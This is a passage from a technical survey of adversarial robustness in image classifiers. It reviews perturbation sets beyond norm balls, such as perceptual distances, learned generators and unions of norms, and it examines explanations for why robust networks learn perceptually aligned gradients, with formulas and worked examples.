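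They also saw a deeper problem, which is that the Wasserstein distance measures how far each part of the brightness moves but not whether the parts move in the same direction. Scrambling neighbouring pixels can therefore produce as small a distance as a shift. Limiting how much the directions vary would help, but it would make the set non-convex and the projection much harder. Wong and colleagues had noticed that their perturbations followed the shapes in the image, which looked like evidence of a more natural set. Wu and colleagues traced this to the term that spreads out the brightness. Their more exact attacks moved just a few pixels and showed no such structure, so the worst changes in the set look less natural than the early results suggested.

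None of the three papers tested human observers.

### Unions and intersections of balls

If no single ball is right, one could require robustness to several. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained networks on the union of several sets Δ₁, …, Δₖ in two ways. For each image, they first ran a separate attack for each set. The "max" rule trains on whichever attacked image has the highest loss, while the "average" rule trains on all of them:

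max rule: max over i of [max over δ in Δᵢ of L(x + δ, y; θ)]

average rule: (1/k) Σᵢ [max over δ in Δᵢ of L(x + δ, y; θ)]

The max rule matches an adversary who may choose any of the sets. The average rule gives every set some influence on each update, even if one of them always produces the highest loss. Both rules require a separate search for each set, so computation grows with the number of sets. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) uses the same construction in learning theory, where calling a perfect attack for each set gives a perfect attack for the union.

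Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to one perturbation set can rule out robustness to another. Their proof uses an artificial distribution from Tsipras and colleagues, in which a classifier that uses only the strong feature x₁ keeps 95% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.06, although the attack moves the mean of the 10,000 weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y. An ℓ1 attack limits the sum of the changes, so a budget of 2 is enough to turn x₁ from +1 to −1. The same budget moves the average of the weak features by only 2/10,000 = 0.0002, and a classifier that uses this average keeps about 99.9% accuracy.

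No classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, which is the same as guessing. After the ℓ∞ attack, inputs with label +1 have x₁ = +1 in 95% of cases, and their weak features have mean −0.03. After the ℓ1 attack, which reverses x₁, inputs with label −1 also have x₁ = +1 in 95% of cases and weak features with mean −0.03. Because the two groups have the same distribution but opposite labels, a classifier that gains accuracy on one group loses the same amount on the other.

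In experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, no network trained on several perturbation sets was as robust to each of them as a network trained on that set alone. On the digits, training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together gave only about 50% accuracy, partly because the networks learned to mask their gradients from the attacks used in training, which left them vulnerable to other attacks.

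*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) presents a version of PGD that can switch between norms during a single search. At every iteration, the method tries one step for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, the resulting network classified 47.0% of test images correctly under the worst of the three norms, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods.

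For human alignment, the drawback of a union is that it includes every image in its balls whose label a person would change. It also leaves out large shifts and rotations, because none of the three balls contains them. The benefit is that the network has to ignore more kinds of noise.

Intersecting balls removes images from the set instead. The capped ℓ1 attacks of Shirian and colleagues search such an intersection, and the projection onto it is exact and simple. It subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every proposed change, lowers any that still exceed the cap to the cap, and adjusts λ until the total meets the budget. For example, with proposed changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, a cap of 0.2 and a budget of 0.4, λ = 0.1 gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 0.4.

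Shirian and colleagues found that the cap has to be applied at every step of the search for an attack. Applying it only to the finished attack lowered attack success by up to 88 percentage points. The tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of an attack's success depended on the attack and the network, ranging from 2/255 to 32/255 on ordinary networks and more widely on robust ones. Intersecting norm balls can exclude changes that are conspicuous in single pixels, but the intersection still omits any shifts that the individual balls omit.

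### Balls in a learned perceptual distance

Another approach is to learn the distance from people. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected a large number of judgements about which of two distorted image patches looked more like an original. They then built a distance called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) from the activations of an image classifier. LPIPS passes both images through the network, rescales the activations at each position to unit length, and adds up the squared differences over several layers:

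d(x, x′) = Σ over layers l of (1/Nₗ) Σ over positions p of ‖wₗ ⊙ (φₗ(x)ₚ − φₗ(x′)ₚ)‖²

Here φₗ(x)ₚ is the list of rescaled activations at position p of layer l, Nₗ is the number of positions, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The weights wₗ, which Zhang and colleagues fitted to the human judgements, set how much each kind of activation counts. LPIPS matched human judgements much better than pixel distances and structural similarity did.

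Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a distance based on a network's activations to define a perturbation set, {x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε}. They aimed to approximate all changes that people do not notice. The activations come from a fixed AlexNet in one version and from the network being trained in the other.

There is no formula for the nearest image inside this ball. One of their attacks therefore replaces the limit with a penalty and maximises

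L(x′, y; θ) − λ max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

While x′ is inside the ball, the penalty is zero and the search only raises the loss. Outside the ball, the penalty pulls x′ back, and the attack increases λ if the penalty is too weak. At the end, the attack moves any image still outside the ball back towards the original.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class part of ImageNet, then tested them with five kinds of attack not used in training, including norm-bounded attacks, spatial distortion and recolouring. Under the worst of the five, their networks were more than twice as accurate as the next best networks. This is good evidence that a perceptual ball covers a wider range of changes than a norm ball does.

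Participants in a study were also asked whether they could see a difference between original and attacked images, and their answers closely followed the neural distance. But a visible change need not alter what the image shows. A person may notice that a photograph of a dog has become greener and still call it a dog. The study therefore measures how well the set matches the changes people overlook. It is less informative about how well the set matches the changes that leave people's labels the same, which is the match the robust objective assumes.

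### Sets learned from examples of real variation

Instead of learning a distance, one can learn the changes themselves. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, defined the set with a generator g, a network that takes an image x and a short list of numbers z and returns an altered image:

U(x) = {g(x, z) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε}

The list z describes the change, for instance where the light comes from. Building such a set and training on it takes five steps.

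1. Collect pairs. Each pair (x, x̃) shows the same content under two conditions. Wong and Kolter used a collection of indoor scenes that photographers had taken under 25 directions of light, as well as CIFAR-10 images with and without artificial corruptions such as blur.

2. Fit the generator. They used a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder looks at both images of a pair and produces z, with some random noise. The generator has to rebuild x̃ from x and z. A second term in the training loss keeps the values of z close to a standard normal distribution, so that ordinary changes get values near zero and unusual ones get larger values.

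3. Choose ε. The developer encodes pairs that the networks have not seen and picks a radius that covers them. If the values of z follow the normal distribution exactly, the radius depends only on their number. A radius of 2.45 covers 95% of the pairs when z has two entries, and a radius of about 11.2 does so when it has 100.

4. Check the set. For each unseen pair, one searches the ball for the z that brings g(x, z) closest to x̃. A small remaining error means that the set contains the real variation. To check that it contains little else, one measures how much probability random values of z in the ball give to the real altered images. This falls if many of them produce something different.

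5. Train the classifier. PGD now searches over z, and the projection is again the one-line formula for an ℓ2 ball, since the ball is in the space of z and not of pixels. The classifier then updates its weights to give g(x, z) the original label.

Wong and Kolter proved that their kind of autoencoder satisfies versions of both conditions in step 4 if it fits the data well. The classifiers they trained were more robust to adversarial lighting and corruptions, and more accurate on unseen images without an adversary. They could also certify some robustness, because existing methods for ℓ2 balls apply directly to z.

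The second check samples members of the set at random, whereas PGD searches for the member with the highest loss. Suppose one value of z in a thousand makes the generator erase the object. The average over random draws would barely change, but PGD would tend to find those values because they raise the loss most. The classifier would then learn to give the original label to images without the object.

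Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, developed a similar approach for changes such as snow or low light. Their generators can learn from two separate collections, such as street signs in good and in bad weather, without a matching picture of each sign. This makes data much easier to find, but it also makes it less certain that the label stays the same, since no photograph shows what a given sign would look like in snow. They proposed a gradient search over z and two alternatives that draw several values of z at random. One trains on the worst value, much as Engstrom and colleagues did for rotations, and the other trains on all of them.

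The approach treats perturbations and ordinary changes in conditions as one problem. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), therefore covers it under distribution shifts, where the test images come from different conditions than the training images, rather than under perturbations. Some of his experiments there apply a generator learned on one dataset to others, so developers would not have to collect examples of the same variation for each new task.

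A learned perturbation set covers only the kinds of variation in its training data. A generator trained on changes in lighting will not produce rotations, so there is no reason to expect a classifier trained on its images to be robust to rotation.

### Unforeseen perturbations and continual adaptation

All of these sets can leave out changes that people ignore, so a fair test should use changes that were not used in training. Kang, Kaufmann and others developed such a test from 2019 on, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. The first version had four new attacks, which add fog, snow, a striped texture or JPEG compression distortions. The attacker adjusts the details of each effect to raise the model's loss. A later version, with Kaufmann as first author, has eighteen new attacks.

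Accuracy under fog and accuracy under snow are hard to compare, because one attack may simply be stronger. In the first version, the researchers therefore ran each attack at six strengths and divided the model's total accuracy by that of networks trained specifically against the attack:

score = 100 × (sum of the model's six accuracies) / (sum of the specialists' six accuracies)

If the model's accuracies add up to 150 percentage points and the specialists' to 200, the score is 75. The researchers found that robustness in an ℓ∞ ball is a poor predictor of robustness to the new attacks, and that the defences of the time offered little protection against them.

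Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite their earlier benchmark, which tested defences against a wide range of attacks, including unforeseen ones. The best defence had only 3.3% accuracy under the attack that reduced its accuracy most. They conclude that no single model is likely to withstand all present and future kinds of attack, and propose that developers plan to update a model after releasing it.

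They express this as a list of conditions on a model over time. The attacker knows a collection of perturbation sets, which can only grow. When a new set appears at time t′, the model must

- keep its error on the earlier sets below a limit δₖ;
- keep its error on the enlarged collection below a looser limit δᵤ, since some loss against a new attack is unavoidable;
- after a short time Δt for retraining, bring the error on all the sets below δₖ;
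- stay accurate on unaltered images throughout.

Dai and colleagues call this adversarial resilience when the defender sees only the attacked inputs. In an easier version, continual adaptive robustness, the defender also learns how the new set is defined and can generate training examples.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) updates a robust network as new attacks appear. Simply training the network further on a new attack makes it less robust to the old ones. The paper proves that the gap in a model's robustness between two attacks depends on how far each attack moves the model's raw scores, so its method penalizes that movement during both initial training and later updates. In tests on three datasets with more than 100 combinations of attacks, the penalty improved robust accuracy and added little training time.

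These methods are designed for security, where any successful attack is a reason to update. If they were used to make a model more human-aligned, someone would also have to check each new set against human labels before adding it, because an attack may succeed by changing what people see. The scheme of Dai and colleagues never removes sets from its collection, so if one set contains a stroke that turns a 0 into an 8, each update would train the model to ignore that stroke again.

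### When the set depends on a trained network

Perceptual distances and generators both rely on a network to define which changes count as small. Robust training is supposed to correct the differences between network and human perception, but this network's own errors can shape the perturbation set. The set may include changes that look large to people and exclude changes that look small to them.

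If the network behind a perceptual distance reacts strongly to noise too faint for people to see, the distance between an image and its noisy copy will be large, and the perturbation set will leave out a change that people ignore. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) showed in *E-LPIPS* that this happens. They attacked LPIPS and found that it can assign badly wrong distances, as expected of a function built from an ordinary classifier. As a remedy, they averaged the distance over many random transformations of both images.

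The opposite error, a small distance between images that people see as different, is worse for human alignment. If the network used to measure distance gives a 0 and an 8 nearly the same activations, even a tiny ball around one contains the other, and training on that ball teaches the classifier to ignore the difference. Jacobsen and colleagues had already shown that networks can give the same outputs to images that look completely different, though LPIPS is less prone to this error because it compares several layers. The risk is greatest when the distance comes from the network being trained, because any difference the network stops representing becomes part of the perturbation set, and training then discourages the network from representing it again.

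*R-LPIPS* (2023) makes the distance harder to attack by building it from adversarially trained features. In 2026 Zaher and colleagues also used a robust network to measure distance for their counterfactual explanations. But training a robust network also requires a perturbation set, usually a norm ball, and the ball's mismatches with human judgement can carry over into the features. Robust features may still be a better basis for a distance than raw pixels, but how well such a distance agrees with human judgement has to be measured.

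*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023) alters an image, adds noise, and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The search follows the gradient through the whole process, looking for images that fool the classifier after the diffusion model has made them look natural again. The resulting set contains images that are likely under the diffusion model and close to the original. However, a natural-looking image can still show something different from the original, because a diffusion model trained on dogs and cats can produce natural images of either.

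*SCOOTER* (2025) tested whether people could tell such images from real ones. It collected ratings from 346 participants for six attacks that do not bound the norm of the change, three that alter colours and three that use diffusion models. Participants could tell the images from real ones for all six attacks, which counts against the claim that the attacks are imperceptible. The attacks could still be suitable for robust training, which only requires that the image's true label stay the same, but ratings of how real an image looks do not show whether it does.

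Automatic measures cannot replace such studies. Shirian and colleagues found that some capped attacks had lower LPIPS distances than uncapped ones, but explicitly declined to conclude that people would find the changes harder to see.

Among the perturbation sets proposed for training, the perceptual ball of Laidlaw and colleagues has the most direct human evidence, because they compared its distance with what observers noticed. The papers on rotations, Wasserstein balls, unions and learned generators relied on general knowledge of perception, the source of the data, or the researchers' own inspection of the images. Pairs of photographs of the same scene provide some human agreement, since people would label a chair the same way under different lighting, but that agreement does not extend to the images an adversarial search finds between the photographs. These proposals lack the test that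 Tramèr and colleagues ran on norm balls in 2020, in which people label the images from the set that are most likely to have changed class.

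## Why robust models learn recognisable features: explanations from 2019 to 2026

Engstrom, Santurkar and their colleagues got stripes, limbs and whole animals out of robust classifiers just by following gradients. A network that has to ignore whatever people ignore will lose some features that people do not see, but this does not explain why the features it keeps are recognisable. Since 2019 several groups have tried to explain why, some from the geometry of image space and others from how adversarial training changes a network's weights.

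### Perceptually aligned gradients

The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels has one number for each pixel value, so one can display it as a picture. It shows which small change to the image would raise the score fastest. Researchers call the gradient perceptually aligned if people recognise structure in it. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that the term covers several related observations. A robust network's gradient highlights the object rather than distracting parts of the image. Changing the image along the gradient for many steps makes the target class appear in it. Averaging a network's gradients over many noisy copies of an image also tends to give a sharper picture than a standard network's single gradient does.

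Researchers have mostly judged gradient alignment by eye. They usually attack the model with a radius far larger than in training, as Tsipras and colleagues did. If the altered photograph shows features of the target class, they consider the gradients aligned.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used this test to find out whether the effect comes from adversarial training or from robustness itself. They took networks made robust in another way, called randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier averages a network's output f over noisy copies of the image:

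f̂(x) = E[f(x + u)], where each entry of u is normal noise with standard deviation σ

If one class leads by a wide enough margin in this average, the smoothed classifier provably gives the same answer everywhere in an ℓ2 ball around x. In their main experiments, they trained the underlying network on images with random noise and did not use adversarial examples.

Kaur and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet network with an ℓ2 radius of 40, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The altered photographs took on visible features of the target class, as with an adversarially trained network but not an ordinary one. With σ = 1, the attack tended to produce one coherent object, while with σ = 0.25 it scattered fragments across the picture. Images generated from random starting points were less convincing as wholes. A "solar dish", for instance, consisted of several overlapping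 dishes.

So recognisable gradients do not require adversarial training. But smoothing may clean up the gradient as well as making the classifier robust. It averages the classifier's outputs over noisy copies of an image, which also averages their gradients, so gradient noise that differs between copies cancels out. Training on noisy images may matter too. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) derives how the training loss changes as the noise grows and finds that this change contains an objective that aligns gradients.

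### Robustness off the manifold

Srinivas and colleagues proposed a more general explanation. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible images, and researchers often picture this part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Some small changes to a photograph lead along this surface to other plausible photographs, but most lead off it and produce a photograph with added static.

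Let u be a small random change to x, and let u_off be the part of u at right angles to the manifold. For a single output f, Srinivas and colleagues compare how much each of them changes the output:

ρ = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

A small ρ means that the model reacts much less to changes off the manifold than to changes in general. They call this relative off-manifold robustness, and they proved that, for very small noise, ρ equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. This is because a tiny change u alters the output by the dot product of u and the gradient, so each part of the gradient contributes to the average squared change in proportion to its squared length. If the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 4 off it, ρ = 16/25 = 0.64. If training reduces the off-manifold length to 1, ρ falls to 0.1 and the gradient points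 almost entirely along the manifold, towards other plausible photographs.

It is less obvious why robust training should have this effect, since a norm ball treats all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues answer that the ordinary training loss does not. Consider images with two pixels, where the first is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the second is always 0. A linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ trained on the squared error never changes w₂, because the second pixel contributes nothing to its output. The weight keeps its random starting value, and an attacker can exploit it. Now add a penalty on the size of the gradient, one simple form of robust training:

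(w₁ − 1)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

The minimum is at w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 1/(1 + λ). The loss on the data does not depend on w₂, so the penalty shrinks w₂ to zero, but shrinking w₁ increases that loss. With λ = 0.1, w₁ is therefore 0.91. With λ = 9, w₁ drops to 0.1 and the model becomes nearly insensitive to the pixel that matters. Srinivas and colleagues gave a version of this argument for linear models. They hypothesised that it also applies to deep networks, and tested this but did not prove it.

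They also distinguished the parts of a photograph that carry information about the label, the signal, from the rest, the distractor. If cats and dogs appear against the same variety of backgrounds, the background is a distractor. The best possible classifier, called the Bayes-optimal classifier, knows the true probability of every image under each class. Its gradient for class i is

∇ log p(i|x) = ∇ log p(x|i) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇ log p(x|j)

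The distractor contributes the same amount to the gradient of every class. The probabilities p(j|x) add up to 1, so subtracting the sum removes exactly that amount and leaves only the signal. Srinivas and colleagues conjectured that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie on this signal manifold.

In their experiments, they trained CIFAR-10 networks with several robust methods and at many strengths. To estimate the manifold, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers (here 128) and rebuilds it. They also replaced judgement by eye with a number. A diffusion model supplies an estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more probable, and they used LPIPS to measure how similar the network's gradient looks to that direction. As they increased the strength of robust training, the networks passed through three regimes:

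1. **Weak robustness.** The network is accurate, but noise off the manifold still changes its output more than noise along it, and its gradients look meaningless.
2. **Bayes-aligned robustness.** Sensitivity off the manifold has fallen below sensitivity along it, which has stayed roughly constant. Accuracy is still good, and the similarity to the diffusion model's direction reaches its peak.
3. **Excessive robustness.** The network also becomes insensitive to changes along the manifold. Accuracy drops steeply and the gradients become less similar to the diffusion model's direction again.

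The same sequence appeared with a gradient penalty, with noise and with ℓ2 adversarial training, so it doesn't depend on one method. It also fits the digit experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, in which networks trained with a large perturbation ball ignored changes that turned one digit into another. Srinivas and colleagues recommend that developers not make models more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier, though nobody knows how robust that classifier is for photographs.

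In another test, they placed the letter A, which had no relation to the label, above or below each handwritten digit. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger.

The measurements on CIFAR-10 are weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest. A 128-dimensional manifold leaves 2,944 directions off it, so a gradient spread evenly over all directions has 96% of its squared length off the manifold. Noise of a given length would still change the output equally along the manifold and off it. For half of the gradient's squared length to lie on the manifold, noise along the manifold would have to change the output nearly five times as much as equally large noise off it. A network can therefore reach the second regime while most of its gradient still points off the manifold.

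The explanation by Srinivas and colleagues also conflicts with the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, which suggest that faint patterns invisible to people predict the class of real photographs. Srinivas and colleagues' definition of signal includes such patterns, because they carry information about the label. The Bayes-optimal classifier would therefore use them, and its gradients would contain structure that people don't recognise. An autoencoder with 128 numbers per image probably discards most patterns that fine, so the experiments by Srinivas and colleagues may have counted them as off-manifold noise. If so, robust training favours the coarse part of the signal, which happens to be the part people see best.

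### Training directly for aligned gradients

If robustness produces aligned gradients, one can ask whether aligned gradients produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks on unaltered images only, with an extra term that pulls the gradient of each class score towards a chosen target:

L(x, y; θ) + λ Σₜ [1 − cos(∇ₓ fₜ(x), g(x, t))]

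Here fₜ(x) is the score of class t, g(x, t) is the target gradient, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the term constrains the direction of the model's gradient but not its length.

The correct gradients are unknown, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. The simple ones point from the image x towards a representative r of class t, giving g(x, t) = r − x. The representative was an arbitrary training image from the class, the average image of the class, or the training image of the class nearest to x. For a more principled substitute, they used a diffusion model to find the direction that makes the image more probable as a member of class t, then subtracted the direction that makes it more probable as an image of any kind.

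They first checked by eye that large changes to an image now produced features of the target class, and then attacked the networks with AutoAttack. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
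| Gradients towards the nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

With the diffusion model's gradients, the network came within about five points of ℓ2 adversarial training on ℓ2 attacks without training on any perturbed images. When the ℓ2 radius doubled to 1, it was more accurate than adversarial training, at 30.43% compared with 18.81%. It was also more accurate under ℓ2 attack on STL, which has only 5,000 training images, at 65.96% compared with about 46%. Adding the gradient term to TRADES, an ℓ∞ method, raised its robust accuracy from 43.54% to 45.78%, and its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, which it had not trained on, from 57.41% to 62.66%.

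These experiments show that shaping the gradients can make a network robust, but it is less clear whether perceptual alignment is the cause. An arbitrary photograph of a dog is a poor guide to what makes a given cat look more like a dog, yet gradients that point towards one such photograph gave 46.63%. If a score's gradient points towards the photograph from everywhere, the score depends only on the image's distance from the photograph. Such a score varies smoothly across image space, and this alone may make it harder to attack. The diffusion model's results count against this explanation. Its gradients worked best, and on a different architecture, a vision transformer, they gave 61.02% while the simple substitutes gave 14% to 15%. A useful control would train towards gradients that are equally smooth but show nothing recognisable.

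The connection also appears in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) found that the more robust a face classifier was, the more often an attacker could use it to reconstruct faces that a separate classifier matched to the right person. The evidence that the gradients themselves match human perception still comes from researchers looking at pictures and from the gradients' similarity to a diffusion model.

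### What adversarial training does to the weights

Other explanations follow the weights through training, on artificial data simple enough for proofs. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Feature Purification* (2020), blame adversarial examples on "dense mixtures" that build up in a network's hidden weights. They assume that each input is a sum of a few features, chosen from a large collection, plus noise:

x = Mz + ξ

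The columns of M are the features, z records how strongly each one is present and is mostly zeros, and ξ is noise. As *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) summarises the result, ordinary training gives a hidden unit a large weight on one feature, Mⱼ, and a very small weight on each of the others:

w ≈ Mⱼ + c Σ Mᵢ, summed over all i other than j, with c close to zero

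Suppose there are 10,000 other features at right angles to one another, and c = 0.02. An ordinary input contains perhaps ten of them at strength 1. Together they add at most 0.2 to the unit's response, which is easy to tell from the 1 that its own feature adds. An attacker can add 0.005 of all 10,000 at once. This change has length 0.5, half the length of a single feature, but it raises the response by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 1, as much as the unit's own feature would.

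Adversarial training removes the mixture and leaves Mⱼ, a process Allen-Zhu and Li call purification. An attack of length 0.5 can then raise the response by at most 0.5. They proved that, on their data, training against a simple gradient-based attack can make a network robust to every perturbation of the same radius, and that no linear classifier can resist such perturbations.

Unlike Ilyas and colleagues, they locate the weakness in the weights, so their explanation does not require fragile patterns in the data. It resembles superposition in that many small false signals add up. Their account also explains why gradients become clearer, since the gradient of a purified unit shows one feature instead of thousands. Whether a person would recognise that feature depends on M, which the theory takes as given.

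In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) assume that the data themselves contain both robust and non-robust features. Each input consists of many patches. Each class has a robust feature, which is strong but appears in only a few patches, and a non-robust feature, which is weak but appears in many. Li and Li compare the robust feature to a cat's ears and the non-robust one to faint texture that looks like noise. A small convolutional network could classify unaltered inputs perfectly with either feature, so what it learns depends on the training.

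When an input is weak, the network's units respond in proportion to the cube of the input. Early in training, the weight on a feature therefore grows in proportion to the square of its current value times the sum of the feature's cubed strength over all patches. If the robust feature has strength 3 in one patch and the non-robust feature has strength 1 in each of 100 patches, the sums are 27 and 100, so ordinary training mostly learns the non-robust feature. If an attacker can change every value by up to 1, they can erase the non-robust feature from every patch but can only reduce the robust feature's strength to 2, which leaves a sum of 8. Adversarial training therefore learns the robust feature.

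Li and Li proved versions of both results and found the same pattern in experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Their model also avoids a weakness of earlier analyses of linear classifiers, in which ordinary training already led to a robust solution, so there was no lack of robustness to explain.

The proofs require the non-robust feature to have a much larger sum of cubes than the robust one, which is demanding. If the robust feature is ten times as strong, there must be well over 1,000 weak patches for each patch that contains it, and a small filter has only about 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image. If it is three times as strong, the number only has to be well above 27. The theory also assumes that strong, rare features are the ones people notice. This is plausible for ears and trunks, but the number of bright pixels in a handwritten digit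 is also robust, and people do not use it to read the digit.

### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9, including images that are not photographs. If these manifolds each fill nearly all of image space, every photograph lies close to the manifold of every wrong class, so small attacks succeed.

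To sample the set, they begin with random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence passes 0.9. They then measure how widely the samples spread. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along the principal directions:

dimension = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The result is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and 3,072 if it is equal in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image. Salvatore and colleagues found about 3,060 for an ordinary network with no robust accuracy, and about 10 for the photographs of a CIFAR-10 class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a dimension of over 130,000 out of 150,528, while photographs of one class had a dimension of about 20.

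To connect dimension with vulnerability, they modelled the class as a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random images differ by 1/6 on average in each squared coordinate. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, the whole difference counts, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, only the part beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is about 509, and with d = 3,060 it is 2. In simulations with radii between 6 and 30, the total fell from about 500 for low dimensions to about 50 for an ellipsoid with all 3,072.

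The ellipsoid model explains why a class with more dimensions is closer, but real adversarial examples are far closer than it predicts. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the largest change in the standard ℓ∞ ball on CIFAR-10 has an ℓ2 length of 1.7, and the standard ℓ2 radius is 0.5.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from ordinary to highly robust. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower dimension, although no one had trained them for this. The distance from random noise to the class also grew as the dimension fell. Even the most robust networks had an average dimension of about 250, compared with 10 for photographs. ImageNet networks followed the same trends.

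Samples from a network with 43% robust accuracy still looked like noise in every class. Some samples from a network with 71% robust accuracy showed a recognisable horse, dog or deer, and these came from the classes with the lowest dimensions, between 80 and 140. Moderate robustness is therefore not enough to make a network's high-confidence images recognisable when the search starts from noise. Even in the most robust networks, the samples' main directions of variation matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

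### Is the comparison with people fair?

Salvatore and colleagues use the photographs of a class to stand in for everything people would confidently put in that class, but people also recognise noisy photographs, drawings and pictures with the wrong colours. If a person still sees a cat after any sufficiently small change to the pixels, the set of images that people confidently call cats has 3,072 dimensions in the strict mathematical sense. The same is true of the corresponding set for any network whose confidence varies continuously. Comparing the dimensions of the human and network sets therefore only makes sense with measures of spread such as the participation ratio.

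Noise affects the participation ratio fairly little. Suppose the photographs have a participation ratio of 10 and their pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, roughly that of CIFAR-10. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the ratio to about 13. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, as strong as the picture, raises it to about 40, still far below 3,060. Drawings and odd colours would raise it further, but nobody has measured by how much.

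The way they sample the network's set is a more serious problem. An ordinary network reaches 0.9 confidence after a small change to the starting noise, so the samples remain almost pure noise. A million samples of pure uniform noise, which varies equally in all directions, would give a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the measured 3,060 may largely describe the starting points. A search that began with photographs would also stop after small changes, and its samples would spread much as photographs do. The experiment does establish that a small change to almost any noise image can move it into any class of an ordinary network, which is certainly not true of people.

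The correlations have the same weakness, because the distance and the dimension both depend on how far the search has to move from the noise. Robust networks are also usually only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, so a search with a fixed threshold of 90% confidence has to exaggerate the class, which could make the samples more alike. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the threshold was a similarity of 0.6, although photographs typically reach about 0.3 with a vague description of their content. CLIP's set for "a photo of a bedroom" therefore probably contains few real photographs of bedrooms. That set had about the same dimension as the set for a string of random letters.

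Salvatore and colleagues argue that fragile features alone cannot explain why robust networks' class regions shrink in so many directions. But a network that stops using thousands of fragile patterns has fewer ways to become confident, so the dimension of its class regions should fall under that explanation too. A direct test would be to train a network to have low-dimensional class regions, without adversarial examples, and then measure its robust accuracy.

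### Perturbation sets other than norm balls

The proofs about weights depend most on the norm ball. Allen-Zhu and Li consider perturbations up to a fixed radius, and purification works because the attacker can add a little of every feature at once, which an attacker who can only rotate an image can't do. Li and Li prove their results for the ℓ∞ ball and state that they extend to ℓp norms for p ≥ 2, which leaves out ℓ1. In the example with 100 weak patches, an ℓ1 attacker can erase the robust feature with a perturbation of size 3 but would need one of size 100 to erase the non-robust feature. Training against that attacker should therefore favour the non-robust feature, which people do not see.

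Randomised smoothing can use any random change in place of pixel noise, but Kaur and colleagues tested only the ℓ2 version. The training method of Ganz and colleagues needs no perturbation set, but they measured the resulting robustness with norm-bounded attacks. Salvatore and colleagues also define their manifold without a perturbation set, but they compared it only with ℓ∞ robustness.

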